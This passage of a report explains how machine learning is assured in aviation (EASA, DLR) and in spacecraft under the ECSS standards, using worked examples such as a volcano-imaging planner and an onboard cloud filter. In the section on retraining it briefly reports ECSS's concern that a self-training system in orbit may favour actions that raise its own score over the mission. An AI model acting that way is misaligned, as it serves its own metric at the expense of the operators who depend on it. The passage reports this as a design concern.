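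Developers could collect some of that evidence through shadow operations, in which the AI runs during real flights without affecting them. Engineers could record what the camera would have reported and compare it with transponder data. These flights would test the detector in real weather, but they would not show how pilots change their behaviour once they depend on it.

### Putting the framework into practice

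EASA has tried the guidance on its own use cases. Issue 02 includes a visual landing system developed with Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system with Boeing, and a model that predicts aircraft climb and descent rates for air traffic control. EASA says the guidelines were only partially applied, so these use cases demonstrate individual objectives and are not complete approvals.

Researchers at DLR have worked on the step before training, in which developers turn a description of the aircraft's job into conditions for the network. Their first paper, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), treats this as central to learning assurance. The follow-up, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), points out that EASA specifies objectives but not the tools or processes for meeting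 them, and proposes a sequence of documents to fill the gap:

1. A concept of operations describes how people will use the system.
2. The operational domain states the conditions for the system as a whole.
3. A functional decomposition divides the system's job among its parts.
4. The ODD states the conditions for the part that contains the trained model.

The traffic camera shows why the last step needs engineering work. The operational domain might include a glider with a 15-metre wingspan at distances from 2,200 to 12,340 feet. Suppose the camera's image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60°. The glider's wings span about 85 pixels at the near limit and 15 at the far one. Seen head-on at the far limit, a fuselage 0.8 metres high is less than one pixel tall. The training and test images must include aircraft that appear this small, and the developers may find that no network can detect them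 reliably. They would then need a better lens or a slower drone, and they would know this before labelling any images.

The DLR method makes such gaps easier to find and gives a regulator a record of where each condition came from. The acceptable miss rate for a 15-pixel glider still has to come from the aircraft's safety assessment.

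## Spacecraft: the European ECSS standards

No airworthiness authority certifies a satellite's software. The ECSS standards become binding when a customer, such as the European Space Agency (ESA), writes them into a contract with a supplier, such as the company that builds the satellite. The ECSS system is based on this relationship between customer and supplier.

The customer first tailors each standard, choosing the requirements that suit the mission and adding others. *Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025), which covers uncrewed spacecraft, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ECSS expects tailoring to turn each recommendation into a requirement or remove it. The customer, who wants the satellite to launch on time, also judges the evidence, whereas in aviation a regulator who is not a party to the sale does so.

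### Long silences and new software

ECSS requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions this is typically ten days plus the longest conjunction, when the Sun disrupts radio signals. A conjunction with Mars lasts about two weeks, so a Mars orbiter would have to operate without contact for about 24 days. Even when contact is possible, a command can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, which is too slow to stop a manoeuvre that is going wrong.

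Engineers usually can't bring a spacecraft back for repair, but they can change its software. Operators must be able to load any changeable area of memory, check new software before enabling it, and choose which version runs after the next restart. The memory must have room for at least two complete versions per processor module, so a bad update need not leave the spacecraft without working software. Updates are therefore a routine part of operations, whereas a change to an approved aircraft must go through safety assurance again.

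### Four levels of autonomy

ECSS sorts normal operations into four levels, shown here for a satellite that photographs volcanoes.

| Level | What it means | What the satellite does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | Ground control in real time, with stored commands only for safety | Takes a picture when a controller sends the command |
| E2 | Carries out a plan made on the ground | Photographs Etna at 10:42 from a timetable loaded the day before |
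| E3 | Adapts to events | Detects heat from an eruption and starts a stored procedure that takes five more pictures |
| E4 | Replans to reach a goal | Finds Etna under cloud, moves it to tomorrow and photographs Vesuvius instead |

The levels describe who decides what the satellite does next, whether or not it uses machine learning. Fault handling has separate requirements, so even an E1 satellite must be able to put itself into a safe state.

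### What an E4 requirement can state

At the first three levels, people write the commands in advance, so a customer can require a specific response and a tester can check it. ECSS has detailed requirements for timetables, stored procedures and actions triggered by events. At the fourth level, E4, it names the function, "goal-oriented mission re-planning", but refers to no requirements for it.

A satellite can photograph ten volcanoes in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, so nobody can review every plan before launch. A customer can instead set conditions that every plan must meet. With invented figures, these might be:

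- The battery shall never fall below 40%.
- The camera shall never point within 30° of the Sun.
- If the planner takes longer than 60 seconds, the satellite shall keep its previous plan.
- Over 1,000 simulated weeks, the planner shall obtain at least 90% as many clear pictures as the best plans found by a computer on the ground.

An ordinary program on board can check the first two conditions before the satellite carries out a plan. Suppose the battery is at 70% and each picture, including the turn towards the target, uses 8%. Three pictures leave 46%, but a fourth would leave 38%, so the program rejects any plan with four pictures before the next recharge. This sum is reliable because ECSS requires each configuration of the spacecraft to use a predictable amount of resources. The program does the job of the monitor in ASTM F3269, and the last plan from the ground is the backup.

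The last condition depends on how realistic the simulated weather is and on what the customer counts. A planner that maximises the number of clear pictures could keep returning to volcanoes in deserts and neglect those in the cloudy tropics. To prevent this, the customer would need to add a minimum for each volcano.

Some of ECSS's general requirements also apply to an E4 planner. Operators must be able to switch off each autonomous function separately and see the values it uses and produces. The spacecraft must report its significant actions and avoid, or recover from, conflicts between its own decisions and commands scheduled from the ground. These requirements help operators find out what the planner did and stop it from doing the same thing again, although the off switch is no help during a conjunction. They set no standard for the quality of the planner's plans.

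### The machine-learning handbook

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), numbered ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, mainly covers supervised and unsupervised learning. It borrows heavily from aviation, including EASA's definitions and the life cycle in AIR6988. It excludes category A software, which has no separate safeguard and could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a loss of life. It covers category B, which includes software that could cause the loss of a whole mission. In aviation, the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 goes only as high as level C, but losing an uncrewed satellite is usually expensive rather than deadly.

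A handbook supports the standards but contains no requirements, so a supplier can ignore its advice without breaching a contract unless the customer has turned that advice into requirements. Much of the advice is general, and the customer would have to make it more specific first. For example, the handbook recommends that each data set properly represent all the cases the model must handle, but the contract would need a requirement such as "at least 500 pictures of snow in low sunlight".

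ECSS's draft for public review, the *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), was more ambitious than the published edition. Qualification is the formal demonstration that a product is fit for its mission. ECSS removed the word from the published title and changed "Data Qualification" to "Data Quality" and "System Testing and Qualification" to "System Testing". It also replaced the draft's matrices for rating the severity and probability of a failure with a reference to its general standard on failure analysis. The published claims are more cautious too. According to the draft, AI could respond intelligently to behaviour it had not met in training, and the published edition adds that this behaviour must lie within the training domain.

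A binding counterpart to the handbook may follow. A chart from ECSS (2025) lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. The "ST" in the number means that it is a standard. ESA has also run a research project on verifying machine learning, with use cases in satellite telemetry, visual navigation and Earth observation. ESA describes the work as a step towards extending the handbook and establishing an industry-wide standard.

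The 2023 draft reported that NASA had no standard for engineering or qualifying AI and left the matter to each project. The published edition makes the same point about space agencies in general, without naming NASA.

### Data, training and tests

Developers of space systems often have no real data because the satellite has not flown yet. ECSS expects them, before choosing a model, to combine several sources, such as simulations and laboratory measurements with the real equipment, and to assess how well each represents conditions in orbit. They should then start with the simplest model that could work and compare it with a solution that does not use machine learning.

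The handbook gives typical ways to divide the data. With fewer than 10,000 examples, developers might use 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. With more than a million, they might use 98%, 1% and 1%. The smaller percentage can provide much stronger evidence because the test set is larger. If a model makes no errors on 500 test examples, a tenth of 5,000, its error rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If it makes none on 10,000, which is 1% of a million, the rate is below about 0.03%, with the same confidence.

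One of the suggested tests, neuron coverage, is meant to replace structural coverage, which works poorly for networks. It measures the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. In the earlier example of two neurons that warn a taxiing crew, a test 30 metres to the left switches on one neuron, and one 30 metres to the right switches on the other. The faulty network passes both tests and reaches 100% neuron coverage, so this measure would not have exposed the wrong weight either.

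ECSS also suggests flipping bits on purpose to see how the model's performance changes. This test matters more in space than in most aircraft, because radiation in orbit can flip a bit in memory and change a weight even in a frozen model. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. To protect the model, ECSS suggests using voting systems or several models.

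### Safety cages

At system level, ECSS recommends a failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers ask what would happen if each function did not run, gave a wrong result or ran at the wrong time. If a failure could cause the loss of the mission or worse, they should consider a safety cage, the handbook's name for an arrangement much like run-time assurance.

In one of its examples, a spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and a network estimates the distance between them from camera images. A Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that combines earlier measurements with a model of the motion, calculates upper and lower limits for that distance. If the spacecraft was 100 metres away and closing at half a metre per second, it should be about 95 metres away ten seconds later. A network estimate of 80 metres would raise an alarm, and the spacecraft could then rely on other sensors or move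 away.

The handbook's rule for building a cage is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", which is meant to avoid failures with a common cause. The two-network runway sign reader breaks this rule.

### A satellite that discards cloudy pictures

Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 pictures a day, of which 400 are clear, but can send only 450 to the ground. A network on board labels each picture clear or cloudy, and the satellite deletes those labelled cloudy. It keeps 392 of the clear pictures and, by mistake, 30 of the cloudy ones, so it sends 422.

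Under the handbook's scheme, the filter would probably be category C, since deleting every picture would seriously degrade the mission. It could be category D if operators had an approved procedure for noticing the problem and switching the filter off. The developers would list the conditions it must handle, such as snow, sea ice, smoke and low sunlight, and test each separately.

ECSS also gives a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which combines the share of kept pictures that are clear with the share of clear pictures that are kept. A model should score above 0.9, and developers should reject one that scores below 0.8. This filter scores

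F1 = (2 × 392) / (2 × 392 + 30 + 8) ≈ 0.95.

But suppose all eight lost pictures show glaciers, and the satellite takes only ten clear pictures of glaciers a day. The filter deletes 80% of them and still gets an excellent score. Testing glaciers separately would reveal this, but only if someone had thought to list them.

A simple safety cage would help. The satellite knows where its camera is pointing, so an ordinary program could keep every picture of a known glacier, cloudy or not. If the satellite photographs glaciers 25 times a day, this adds at most 23 pictures and brings the total to 445, which still fits. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) also recommends a deterministic fallback. Here it could be a fixed brightness threshold, although that would also confuse snow with cloud.

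Operators can see the cloudy pictures that the satellite sent by mistake, but the clear ones it deleted by mistake are hard to find. The satellite could send a small preview of each rejected picture and keep the original for a few days. At 1/200 of the full size, previews of all 578 rejected pictures would take up about as much space as three full pictures.

ECSS's operability standard may already require something similar. When a spacecraft processes telemetry measurements on board, operators must be able to request the raw data, and the standard defines telemetry to include science data. Read literally, the requirement covers the pictures, and operators could not request them if the spacecraft deleted them at once. However, the standard's example is attitude sensor data, and the requirement sets no minimum storage time. The customer would be wise to settle both points in the contract.

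### Sending up a retrained filter

After launch, the team has pictures from the real camera and wants to retrain the network on them. ECSS recommends retraining on the ground unless the model is rather simple. One reason is that a system training itself in orbit may favour actions that supply data for improving its own score over actions that serve the mission.

A similar loop can form on the ground. If the new training set contains only what the old filter kept, it will have hardly any pictures of glaciers, and the new network may learn the same mistake. The team therefore needs some rejected pictures at full size.

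Combined, the handbook and the operability standard suggest roughly this procedure:

1. Check the new data, retrain the network and repeat the original tests, including those on the compressed version that will run on board.
2. Send the new weights. Ten million 32-bit weights take 83 minutes at 64 kilobits per second, or nine passes of ten minutes over a ground station. With 8-bit weights, three passes are enough.
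3. Confirm that the upload is correct, and keep the old version on board.
4. Run both filters on every picture while the old one still decides. If they disagree on 20 pictures a day, the satellite can send all 20 for people to judge.
5. Let the new filter decide for a small share of pictures, then gradually increase the share if it performs well.

The fourth step does not reveal mistakes that both filters make, so the previews are still necessary.

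Neither document limits how many clear pictures the filter may delete, overall or for any type of scene. They also do not specify how long the two filters should run together or whether the operator may approve the new one without anyone else's approval. A contract could require that the filter delete no more than 2% of clear pictures in each listed type of scene. To show this for glaciers with 95% confidence, the team would need about 150 independent clear pictures with none deleted. At ten a day, this would take at least 15 days, and longer if the satellite keeps photographing the same few glaciers in the same light.
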